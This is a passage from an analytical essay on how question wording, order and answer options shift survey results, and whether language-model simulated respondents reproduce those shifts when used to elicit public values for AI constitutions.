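Kalton and Schuman note that researchers have often found no order effect, even between questions on closely related subjects. In early tests, the abortion effect seemed to disappear when unrelated questions came between the two abortion questions. But some effects occur simply because a general question follows a specific one. In a British experiment on driving, 34% of people said that general standards had fallen when they were asked about this first, compared with 27% when they were asked after a question about young drivers. Nearly all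 the difference came from people aged 45 or older.

A longer series of earlier questions can also change what people report about their own lives. In an American crime survey, interviewers asked a random half of the adults about neighbourhood safety and the police before asking whether they had been victims of crime. They reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. Earlier questions can affect political answers too. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of those who had just rated President George W. Bush.

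Anyone who votes on a long list of principles for an AI is in a similar position, because they read every principle after the first in the context of earlier ones.

### The QQ equality

Order effects also follow a regularity that the separate percentages don't show. The usual example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans in September 1997. Gallup asked half of them whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Vice President Al Gore was, and asked the other half in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% first and 60% second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each man's question came first and 3 points when it came second.

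Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, looked at the pair of answers each person gave. Their figures leave out people who did not answer yes or no, so the ratings differ slightly from those above.

| Clinton honest? | Gore honest? | Share when Clinton came first | Share when Gore came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes | No | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
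| No | Yes | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No | No | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

When the question about Gore came first, more people called both men honest and fewer called neither honest. But the share who gave the two men different answers was almost the same, at 0.221 (0.0447 + 0.1767) in one order and 0.225 (0.0255 + 0.1991) in the other.

The QQ equality is the prediction that these two sums will match. Call the questions A and B, and let *p*₁ be a share among people who answered A first and *p*₂ a share among people who answered B first. Then

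*q* = [*p*₁(A yes, B no) + *p*₁(A no, B yes)] − [*p*₂(A yes, B no) + *p*₂(A no, B yes)] = 0

For Clinton and Gore, *q* is about −0.003. Ordinary probability doesn't require *q* to be near zero, because the two sums come from different groups of people. QQ stands for "quantum question", because Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The equality has no adjustable parameters, so researchers can't tune it to fit a survey's results.

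Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then tested the equality on much more data in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, with 651 to 3,006 participants in each national study. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that the equality held closely across 72 datasets. Seventy of these were national surveys, and Inside Science reports that 66 came from Pew Research Center and four from Gallup.

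Busemeyer and Wang (2015) include a scatterplot in *Quantum Cognition* that shows roughly how closely the equality held. For each of the 70 surveys, they calculated how much question order changed the share of people answering "yes" to A and "no" to B, and how much it changed the share answering "no" to A and "yes" to B. If the equality were exact, the two changes would cancel out. Their correlation was −0.82, where perfect cancelling would give −1. Some scatter is unavoidable with samples of this size.

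The clearest exception to the equality is a 1999 Gallup poll that asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. About 34% of people gave the two players different answers when Rose came first, but only 19% did when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer explain that the equality assumes only the previous answer changes the context of the second question. In this poll, the interviewers also read out background on each player before asking about him. Questions about AI often need background too, and we should not expect a survey that supplies it between the questions to satisfy the equality.

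Other failures of the equality are less certain. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) reanalyses 73 pairs of questions and singles out six. One of the six departs from the equality with a p-value of 0.008, but 73 tests have a 52% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.01 even if the equality always holds. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) also cites a later experiment whose data break the equality.

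Despite its name, the equality is weak evidence that there is anything quantum about human judgment. Kang proves that a simple habit would produce it as well. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answer the second question as if it stood alone. Let *a* and *b* be the shares who say yes to A and to B when each question comes first. The share who give different answers is then

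(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

in either order, so *q* is zero. This particular habit can't be the whole story, because it would make order effects larger when *a* and *b* are further apart, and Wang and colleagues found practically no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds with a class of models in which people repeat choices. Whatever the cause, the equality is a rare case of a precise numerical pattern in how people react to question order.

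### Changing the answers on offer

People's answers can also depend on the replies a question allows. Many surveys present a statement and ask whether people agree. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which some people were given the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others were given the statement that social conditions are more to blame. Anyone who agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Evidently, some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which researchers call acquiescence.

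The tendency to agree with survey statements appears in studies decades apart. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that changing a General Social Survey item about women in politics from agree-or-disagree to a choice between two positions affected answers in 1974 and generally did so again in 1982. More recently, *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* found that acquiescence can distort both the estimated number of people who hold a belief and that belief's correlation with education and ideology.

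The public constitution that Huang and colleagues compiled also came from votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass". If the participants were as inclined to agree with statements as the people in the crime experiment, they would have given undue support to a statement that an AI should report its users or to one that it should never do so, depending on which a participant happened to write first.

Adding a middle option has an even larger effect on the totals. Kalton and Schuman review two sets of experiments in which explicitly offering one increased the share of neutral answers, by 10 to 20 percentage points in the first set and by 15 to 49 in the second. In the first set, the new neutrals came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between supporters and opponents didn't change. In the second set, the balance changed in two of the three experiments that could show it. The invented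 company's option B, urging the user to report the defect, is also a middle option. If the company had offered only confidentiality and reporting, it could not safely assume that B's supporters would have split evenly between them.

The order of the options usually matters less. Kalton and Schuman describe a slight tendency to favour the first option in written questionnaires. For spoken questions the evidence is mixed. In some older experiments people favoured the last option, while on four simple questions from the 1970s the first option had an advantage of only about two points. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed far more data, from 548 experiments in Gallup's telephone surveys. Where there was an effect, it mostly favoured the last option. Effects were most common when the question or the options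 were hard to understand, which is a reason to keep statements of principle short.

The biggest change to a question is to offer no options. Schuman and Presser gave some people a card listing five things to look for in a job and asked which they most preferred. Of those given the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Among people who answered in their own words, the figures were 21.3% and 1.8%. Nearly 60% of the open answers didn't fit any of the five options. They then rewrote the list using what people had said, but it still covered only 58% of the open answers.

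Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that well-made lists sometimes classify people more accurately than open questions do. However, the experiment suggests a risk for value-elicitation projects that supply the outcomes themselves, as Mazeika and colleagues did, because a concern missing from the list can't appear in the results.

### Opinions about unfamiliar things

People will also answer questions about things they have never heard of. In two experiments by Schuman and Presser, interviewers asked about proposed laws that few if any respondents could have known about, and 30% gave an opinion. Other researchers got much the same result with a fictional issue. When the interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share who gave one on the two real proposals fell to 10% or less.

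A stronger way to offer a "don't know" option is to ask people first whether they have an opinion. Kalton and Schuman report that this typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points, less on very familiar topics and more on unfamiliar ones. In most cases, opinions among the people who still gave one split in about the same proportions as before. So leaving out the option often inflates the number of people who seem to have a view without changing which side seems to have more support.

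None of these experiments was about AI, so they can't establish how much a given phrase would change people's views on what an assistant should do. A company that wants to know would need to run a split-ballot experiment on its own questions. The experiments on obscure laws are still relevant, because many people have never considered whether a chatbot should report its user, and some of them will answer anyway. Huang and colleagues probably reduced this problem by recruiting only people who followed AI news, but this left out most of the people AI affects.

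People may also misunderstand the question. Kalton and Schuman cite research on British television viewers in which only one of 246 respondents knew how to work out a "proportion" of their viewing time, and many took "weekday" to include Saturday. People are unlikely to understand words such as "agent" or "autonomous" any better.

### Changes that make little difference

Some wording changes have little effect on people's answers. "Do you favour or oppose X?" gets nearly the same result as "Do you favour X?", according to Kalton and Schuman. But naming a real alternative, as in "Do you favour X or Y?", often makes a large difference, because it can introduce a new issue.

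Spelling mistakes may also leave people's answers unchanged. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues list three kinds of misspelling to which they consider people robust: occasional wrong letters, two swapped letters within a word, and words whose middle letters are in random order. Their examples include "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser". The research they cite is mainly about whether readers can still recognise the words, so it is better evidence that people will understand a misspelt question than that they will answer it the same way. It seems safe to assume that an occasional typo won't change their answers. But a question with every long word scrambled might look like a joke or a scam, and people could answer it less seriously.

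Making a question longer can change people's answers even when it asks for nothing new. In experiments on health surveys, researchers compared "What health problems have you had in the past year?" with a longer version that announced the subject, added that the interviewers asked everyone this, and then put the same question. People reported more health problems in response to the longer version. The researchers suggested that it gave them more time to think and made the question seem more important.

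Rewording a question tends to change the differences between groups less than it changes overall support. For example, a new wording may raise support by six points among both men and women, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Schuman and Presser called the assumption that such comparisons hold across wordings "form-resistant correlation". Silber and colleagues found strong evidence for it in their speech experiment, where countries' levels of support under the wordings with and without "the freedom" had a correlation of 0.90.

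Question design can sometimes change the measured differences between groups. *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser, 1977) found that some changes to a question, including changes in a word's tone, can alter how opinions correlate with education. *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Change Surveys* (Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz, 2015) varied the wording and order of questions in a survey of 2,041 American Democrats and Republicans, and suggests that questionnaire design may exaggerate the gap between the parties.

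If correlations are form-resistant, meaning that differences between groups hold up when the wording changes, a researcher could still learn whether older people are more willing than younger people to let an AI report a crime. This wouldn't help when a constitution ranks statements by support, because each statement has its own wording, and a six-point advantage from a well-chosen phrase doesn't cancel out when the statements are compared.

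## If people's answers depend on the wording, what must a simulation get right?

The two versions of Rugg's question about speeches against democracy produced results of 75% and 54%, so a simulation that gave 65% for both would get both wrong. Its figure might still be closer than either survey result to what people thought, or people might have had no settled opinion. That depends on why the answers differed, which survey researchers have disagreed about for decades.

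### Why people's answers move

One explanation is that many people have no opinion to report. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's first answers were also as good as their second answers at predicting their third. If opinions had been changing gradually, we would expect the second answers to predict better. On one issue, the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random.

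The model has an awkward consequence for anyone trying to match a poll. Suppose a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and the rest flip coins. The share who take the same side twice is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

and if this is 13/20, *s* is 0.30. If the people with real opinions favour a policy by 80% to 20%, the poll will report 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 59% support. There is a true answer here, but only three people in ten have it, and a simulation that correctly gives 59% has mostly reproduced coin flips.

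Other researchers thought Converse judged the public too harshly. Christopher Achen argued that nearly everyone has a stable "true attitude", which vague questions measure badly. If so, wording effects are errors, and a simulation should try to estimate that attitude. Converse replied that people who had shown an interest in an issue gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so bad questions can't fully explain the instability. But when Hill (2001) added a third group to the model, people who change their minds for good reasons, the results went against Converse's view that the unstable group is essentially guessing.

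Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, assume that most people have reasons, or "considerations", on both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, especially any the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them. Their theory could explain why answers change without assuming that people answer at random or have true attitudes. In one of their examples, a teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers seem sincere. When interviewers had people talk through an issue before answering, about 75% showed some ambivalence on each of the three issues in the study.

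On this theory, most people have a mix of considerations rather than a single answer, and a poll shows which way the mix leans when a particular question is asked in a particular setting. To predict a wording effect, a simulation would need to capture both the mix and what each wording brings to mind. Getting people to think harder may not produce a truer answer. Zaller and Feldman expected people who had talked through an issue to give steadier answers a month later, but their answers were no steadier, and among the less politically aware they were, if anything, less steady. The comparison is imperfect because only the people who hadn't talked first had an explicit way to say they weren't interested.

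Zaller later concluded that the core of the larger model he built on this idea was sound, but that he had underestimated opinions that political leaders can't easily shape and that people may be unable to express in a survey. A language model learns from what people write, so it could easily miss those opinions too.

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering a survey question into four stages: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment and fit it to the options. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) later developed a book-length theory of answering in *The psychology of survey response*. Wording and context can affect any of the four stages, and whether there is a right answer to recover depends partly on which stage they affect.

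Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal in Congress. Support was 27.5% when the question came right after a block of questions about inflation, and 12.5% when it came after unrelated questions. People who had just answered the inflation questions seem to have assumed the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the experiment was repeated with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared if the question explained the issue, so the effect came from misunderstanding. The teacher understood the question both times, so explaining it better probably wouldn't have helped.

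Other effects come from saving effort. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes how people who are tired, uninterested or faced with a hard question settle for a good enough answer, which he calls satisficing. Some go through all four stages of answering carelessly. Others skip searching their memory and choose whatever looks reasonable, such as the first option on the page or "agree". This could explain acquiescence, the tendency to agree, which appears even without a statement to agree with. When experimenters asked no question and had people guess which answer the experimenters were thinking of, people guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

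If Krosnick is right, many people could give a better answer than the one they gave. A simulation that copied their habit of ticking the first box would match the survey more closely but represent their values less well.

The last explanation is that the question helps to create the preference. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews experiments in which people ranked the same options differently depending on how researchers asked them to choose, even when the methods should have been equivalent. If preferences form during questioning, there may be no complete earlier preference to recover. But the changes may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision had returned to their starting point a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment, so the subjects evidently had some preference before the decision.

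These explanations can each be true of different people, or of the same person on different questions. Many people probably have a firm view on whether an AI should lie to them, but few have one on how long it should wait before alerting a bank. A simulation that gives equally definite answers to both questions leaves out this difference, which a company would want to know about.

### Three targets

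Calling a simulation accurate can therefore mean at least three things. Let *h*(*w*) be the share of real people who say yes to wording *w*, and *m*(*w*) the share of simulated respondents who do.

- **The answer to one exact wording.** The simulation should give the result that a survey with that wording would give, so *m*(*w*) = *h*(*w*).
- **The pattern across wordings.** When the wording changes from *v* to *w*, the simulated result should move as the real one does, so *m*(*w*) − *m*(*v*) = *h*(*w*) − *h*(*v*). For a neutral rewording, both sides are zero.
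- **A value that stays stable across wordings.** If real people support something under every reasonable wording, the simulation should find this. It should also not find a stable majority where people don't have one.

Here is an invented question:

> An AI assistant manages an elderly man's email and bank account. He tells it to send $5,000 to someone who is probably a scammer. Should the assistant be allowed to hold the payment for a day?

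A second version ends with "overrule him and hold the payment for a day". The assistant's action is the same as in the first version, but the new words draw attention to the man's wishes. A third version says "24 hours" instead of "a day", and we will suppose that this change doesn't affect people's answers. The table gives invented results for the public and for two simulations.

| Wording | Public: yes | Simulation 1: yes | Simulation 2: yes |
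|---|---|---|---|
| "hold the payment for a day" | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| "overrule him and hold the payment for a day" | 48% | 70% | 60% |
| "hold the payment for 24 hours" | 62% | 51% | 74% |

Simulation 1 matches the public's support exactly on the first wording, so a company that checked only this result against a survey would think the simulation was accurate. But it gets the effects of changing the wording wrong. Its support rises by 8 points where the public's falls by 14, and it drops by 11 points when "a day" becomes "24 hours". Simulation 2 reproduces the effects of wording exactly, but its support is 12 points too high every time.

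Both simulations miss the third target. They show majority support under all three wordings, but real support falls short of a majority when the question mentions overruling the man. A company using either simulation could wrongly conclude that the public firmly wants its assistant to hold the payment.

The first target is enough for some purposes. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting from measurement. A forecast predicts a result that can be checked later, such as a vote count, and the forecaster need not have spoken to any voters. Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated samples, but he considers language models excellent at prediction and finds that the academic disputes are about what they measure. A simulated answer to one exact wording is a forecast of a survey, so Simulation 1 is sufficient if the company only wants to know how its survey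 will turn out. To decide what an assistant should do, the company still has to explain why it should follow the answers to the "hold the payment" wording rather than the answers to "overrule him".

The second target is more useful for writing questions. The company could have learned from Simulation 2 that "overrule" affects the answers and "24 hours" doesn't, even though all the simulation's totals are wrong. However, a correct pattern doesn't show which wording is best.

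A constitution needs something like the third target, because its principles will apply in situations that the survey didn't describe. This target is also the hardest to test, because someone has to decide which wordings are reasonable, and a company could make almost any result look stable by choosing three wordings that lean the same way. A simulation may also look stable only because it is saturated, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on one answer and so has almost no spread of opinion for a new wording to shift.

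Sometimes there will be no stable majority, and if Zaller and Feldman are right, this should be common. The useful result is then the list of considerations that lead people to each answer. In the example, people want to protect the man from a scam and also want him to control his own money. The company could use this list to write a principle that serves both aims, which a single percentage would not suggest. For instance, the assistant could explain its suspicion and release the payment if the man confirms it.

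### The defence that people are sensitive too

A defender of simulation could argue that people still use polls despite wording effects, so a model's answers need not be steadier than those of the people it imitates.

This view is right that a change in answers between wordings is not in itself a defect. A simulation that gave 62% for all three wordings in the table would be wrong about the public. Answers that depend on the wording aren't worthless either. Zaller and Feldman argue that they can still rest on real considerations, even fleeting ones.

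But the defence covers only the shifts that people share. The first wording change moves the public by 14 points and Simulation 1 by 8 points in the opposite direction. The second, "24 hours", doesn't move the public but moves Simulation 1 by 11 points. Simulation 1 is about as sensitive to wording as people are, but it doesn't react to the same things. The company would learn from the public's shift that people care about the man's right to decide, whereas Simulation 1's reaction to "24 hours" is evidence only about the model.

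People and simulations differ similarly in why their answers change when a question is repeated. The simulated Denise can change her answer between runs by chance alone. The teacher changed answers because something different had come to mind, and an interviewer could ask what it was. A model will also give a reason if asked, but that doesn't show that any member of the public has that reason.

The standard for people is also higher than the defence implies. Survey researchers run split-ballot experiments because they don't trust a single wording. Treating models equally would mean running the same experiments on them and checking that changes in wording shift their answers the way they shift people's.

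Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue for a stricter standard for language models that summarise public submissions to governments. People can hold a human summariser to account, and the biases of many summarisers tend to cancel out because each can read only so much. A single model can apply the same bias to every submission, and its developers have the means to improve it. The argument applies at least as well to simulated respondents, since one model may cast every vote.

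### Accuracy and consent

Even if a simulation met all three targets, a company could only use it to predict the public's answers, and the public would not have actually given them. Similarly, a bank has to ask a customer to accept a new fee even if it correctly predicts that the customer would agree.

Lazar and Manuali develop this objection to proposals to let language models represent voters. They set accuracy aside, and even grant that a good model might follow a person's wishes more faithfully than many politicians do. They ask how such a system would affect six democratic values. Three are good in themselves: having an equal say, authorising those who hold power, and taking part in public life. The other three are benefits of democracy: losers accept the result, people change their minds by dealing with one another, and the group makes better decisions by pooling what its members know.

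A simulation could in principle give everyone an equal vote, but the people it simulates would not be taking part in public life. The systems that Lazar and Manuali examined extrapolate from people's answers to an initial survey, so people have no chance to hear an opponent and reconsider. Lazar and Manuali think exchanging views with opponents is valuable even apart from the better opinions it may produce. Someone on the losing side also has little reason to accept a decision when nobody can inspect how the model reached it.

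The objection about inspection seems the easiest to answer, at least in part. A company can count simulated votes by a simple public rule, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they averaged six votes, but how the model produced each vote would remain obscure. A better model would not address the objection about taking part.

How much this matters depends on what the AI does. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter far more for the coercive power of the state than for a chatbot's conversational norms. They see little harm in using language models to help people design chatbots. That seems reasonable for choosing a chatbot's tone, but the case for asking people is stronger when an assistant has power over them, such as the ability to hold their payments or report them to the authorities.

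Supporters of simulation can reasonably reply that it can supplement surveys of real people rather than replace them. Simulated respondents can help draft or pretest a question that real people then answer. And for people whom a survey leaves out, a rough guess at what they want may be better than none.

The reply works well for drafting. It is weaker for absent people, because they can't object when the guess is wrong, and researchers often have the least data for checking simulations of the groups that are hardest to recruit. A cheap substitute also makes it easier to stop looking for the real people.

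One way to keep people involved would be to let each person design and correct the agent that represents them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain on household energy. Each person answered a survey, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own, and had it revised where the two differed too much. The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about new scenarios.

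Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but on the new scenarios, agreement between people and their agents ranged from nearly complete to very poor. The agents never chose a neutral answer, although some people did. They also gave strong answers more often and resembled one another more than the people did. In one scenario, about slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favour and the person against whenever the two took opposite sides.

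No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent. They had also watched their agent improve during the interview, and people tend to like things they helped to make. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine", in which taking part increases people's trust while hiding errors the agents share.

The study had 12 participants, one model and no comparison group of people whose agents were made without their help, so it can't establish that participation caused the trust. Fell also notes that people's own answers vary on unfamiliar subjects, so the second survey wasn't a perfect standard. This variation doesn't explain why the agents erred in the same direction. Most people know even less about how an AI agent should behave than about their energy supply.

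Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by outsiders. This helps people think through a question, but it makes their approval weaker evidence that the agent represented them, because the agent helped form the opinion they approved.

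### What each use would have to show

In an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli describes rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. He would not use them to learn how voters feel or how they make sense of politics. Whether he would use them to test a message or a position depends on how closely the simulation resembles real people and how much harm a mistake would do. He accepts them for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance. People eliciting values for AI can likewise ask for more evidence as the consequences grow.

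Before a simulation is used for drafting and pretesting, tests would have to show that it tends to flag the wordings that confuse or sway real people. This is a less strict version of the second target. The direction of a shift matters more than its size, and the totals hardly matter. A false alarm takes up some of the team's time, and if the simulation misses a problem, people can still reject the statement or complain about it. But the simulation alone should not determine which statements people see, because they can't vote for one that it has removed.

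A simulation used to fill gaps must meet the first target, because its answers are added to the same totals as real ones. The evidence that it does should come from people like those who are missing, answering the same questions. Accuracy among Americans who follow AI news is only weak evidence of accuracy among those who don't. The simulation should also meet the second target. Otherwise, a phrase that moves real and simulated respondents in opposite directions could create a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. The company should publish how many answers are simulated and the result without them.

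To fully replace real respondents, a simulation would have to meet all three targets on questions about AI behaviour, including new ones, and the company would need to publish which questions the public has no stable preference on. Even then, the company could claim only to have predicted public opinion. To claim the public's consent, it would have to ask real people at some point, for example by letting them vote to accept or reject the finished constitution.

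That vote would mean the most if it took place before the AI was widely used. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries in the same interview about leaders who ask an AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. An assistant trained on simulated opinion could repeat that opinion to the public in millions of conversations. If people adopted its views, as some of Fell's participants did, a later survey might match a prediction that was wrong when the company made it.

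## Do simulated respondents shift when people shift, and hold still when people do?

To respond to question wording as the public does, a simulation has to change its answers when a rewording changes people's answers and keep them the same when it doesn't. Researchers have to test both on the same questions, because a simulation can easily pass one test and fail the other. A program that gave every question the same percentage would ignore every typo, but it would also miss Rugg's 21-point gap between "not allow" and "forbid". A model that changed its answers with every change of text would produce many gaps, and some would match the public's by luck. Many early comparisons between models and surveys tested neither, because they used each question only in the survey's original form.

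### Five biases and three kinds of typo

In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues tested on a large scale whether simulated respondents shift when people do and hold still when people do. They took questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of American adults, and wrote modified versions, making 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions. Some modifications should change people's answers. These turned a choice into an invitation to agree ("Wouldn't you agree that..."), swapped allowing for forbidding, reversed the order of the options, added "don't know", or added or removed a middle option. The rest introduced misspellings, from occasional wrong letters to scrambled words, which should not change people's answers.

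Nine models answered each version of each question 50 times. Six were Llama 2 models from Meta, with a plain text predictor and a chatbot in each of three sizes. Two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the last was Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 that another company had trained to follow instructions. For each model and each kind of change, the researchers averaged the shift across all questions and tested whether the average differed from zero.

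No model shifted as people do on all five biases, and every model shifted significantly after at least one neutral change. The table shows how many significant shifts each model made, followed by its results on the allow/forbid questions in percentage points. A positive figure in the fourth column means the model shifted in the same direction as people. Figures in italics could be due to chance.

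| Model | Biases with a human-like shift (of 5) | Biases with the opposite shift | Shift from allow/forbid wording | Shift from occasional wrong letters, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 1 | −60.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 3 | −55.1 | −9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 1 | −42.2 | −6.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1 | 1 | *−7.1* | −18.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1 | 1 | *−7.3* | −16.0 |
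| Llama 2 70B Chat | 3 | 0 | *+4.0* | *−4.8* |
| Solar | 4 | 0 | *+6.8* | *−3.0* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 1 | +25.3 | −12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1 | 1 | *+8.6* | *−4.5* |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly reproduced the allow/forbid effect, with a shift of 25 points, close to the 21 that Rugg found. But its answers to the same questions also moved by 12 points when a few letters were wrong and by 23 points with one of the other misspellings. This suggests that these answers were easy to move. A researcher who tested only the change of verb could have concluded instead that the model had learned how people react to the two verbs.

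All nine models reacted to neutral changes, but this is weaker evidence against them than it may seem. Of the three kinds of misspelling, occasional wrong letters are the safest to treat as neutral, and three models (Llama 2 70B Chat, Solar and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct) showed no significant reaction to them on any set of questions. Each model was also tested on neutral changes 12 times. If the tests were independent, a model unaffected by misspellings would still have a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold. Tjuatja and colleagues name Llama 2 70B as the most human-like model. They write that it reacted to misspellings on three of the five kinds of question, but their full results show a significant reaction on only one. The case for Solar is about as strong, because it matched people on four biases and leaned in the right direction on the fifth.

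The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't put the modified questions to any people. They took the expected direction of each shift from earlier research, although even people don't reliably show the gap between allowing and forbidding. Some of the question pairs also differ by much more than a verb. One original question asks whether voting is "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" that the country can limit, and the modified one asks whether it is a fundamental right. People might well answer these differently for reasons unrelated to the word "forbid". So the shifts of 42 to 60 points in the plain Llama 2 models are hard to interpret, whereas a 19-point shift from a few wrong letters is almost certainly one the public wouldn't make.

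The comparison between plain models and chatbots is more worrying for anyone using current models, since nearly all of them have had post-training. Developers trained the Llama 2 chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. Compared with the plain models, the chatbots tended to react more to misspellings and less to the changes that move people, except for the middle option. When a misspelling significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chatbot in 21 of 27 cases, and 68% larger on average. This evidence comes from three pairs of old models, and developers have changed their training methods a good deal since.

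Tjuatja and colleagues also measured how closely each model's answers to the original questions matched those of Pew's respondents. A good match did not predict how the model would react to rewording. The two GPT-3.5 models matched the respondents about equally well but behaved very differently when the questions changed.

Another difference concerns firmly held opinions. Earlier research suggests that people who are confident of their views are harder to sway by rewording. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the spread of its answers, using

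−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* / log₂ *n*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that went to option *i* and *n* is the number of options. The result is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when its answers are evenly spread. In the nine models, this measure had no consistent relation to the size of the shifts. So a question on which a simulation wavers isn't necessarily one on which the public would waver.

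The prompt gave these models no persona, though, and asked only for one of the lettered options, so the study tested their default answers. A persona might make their reactions more or less like people's. The researchers also tried GPT-4, which gave a valid answer only about 21 times in 50 and none on nearly a quarter of the questions. It often started with "As a language model" instead.

### Newer models and the last option on the list

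Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended the test to questions about values. They chose 62 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as trust, democracy and what is morally justifiable, and made ten kinds of change to each. The first version of the paper covered nine models and 167,400 simulated interviews, and the later version, which Kang cites, covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews. The basic prompt in the nine-model version contained no persona, as in the earlier study.

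The most consistent result was a preference for the last option. It appeared in all nine of the first models and, according to Kang, in almost all of the 18. Llama-3.1-8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when the researchers reversed the order and moved it from first to last. Mazeika and colleagues trained this model on the votes of their simulated citizen assembly. Llama-3.3-70B, which cast those votes, also favoured the last option.

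People favour the last option mostly when they hear the list, and usually by only a few points. Models show a larger preference for the last option even though they read the list as text, so their behaviour does not match the human pattern.

Larger models were steadier. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change, on more than half of the questions. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did so less than 5% of the time on average. Rupprecht and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

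*D* = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares choosing option *i* in two versions of a question. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

This is a strange standard for a simulation of public opinion, because it penalizes models whose answers vary. The researchers asked each version 25 times. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of saying yes to either version, so the change has no effect on it. Its number of yeses would match exactly in only 11% of comparisons, while a model that always says yes would match in all of them. The larger models also varied less when they answered the same question repeatedly, so some of their steadiness may come from this lower variety rather than a better ability to distinguish the changes that matter.

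Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing individual words with synonyms did, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options changed nearly all of them the most. Even the largest models shifted. Another language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, wrote the paraphrases. The researchers checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning but didn't test them on people. Adding "the freedom" to a question about speech also keeps its meaning, yet it moved Germans' answers by several points. So some of the paraphrases may have moved the models for reasons that would also move the public.

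Typos are easier to judge because it is hard to see why a typing error should change anyone's view on whether democracy is important. Wrong letters changed the models' answers more than swapped letters did. Nearly all the models also gave less stable answers on long scales, so a company that asks for a rating out of ten is likely to get a less stable result than one that offers four options.

The larger models reacted as people do in one respect. Their answers moved toward the centre of the scale when the researchers offered a middle option. The smaller models did this inconsistently.

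### When the answer is "A" both times

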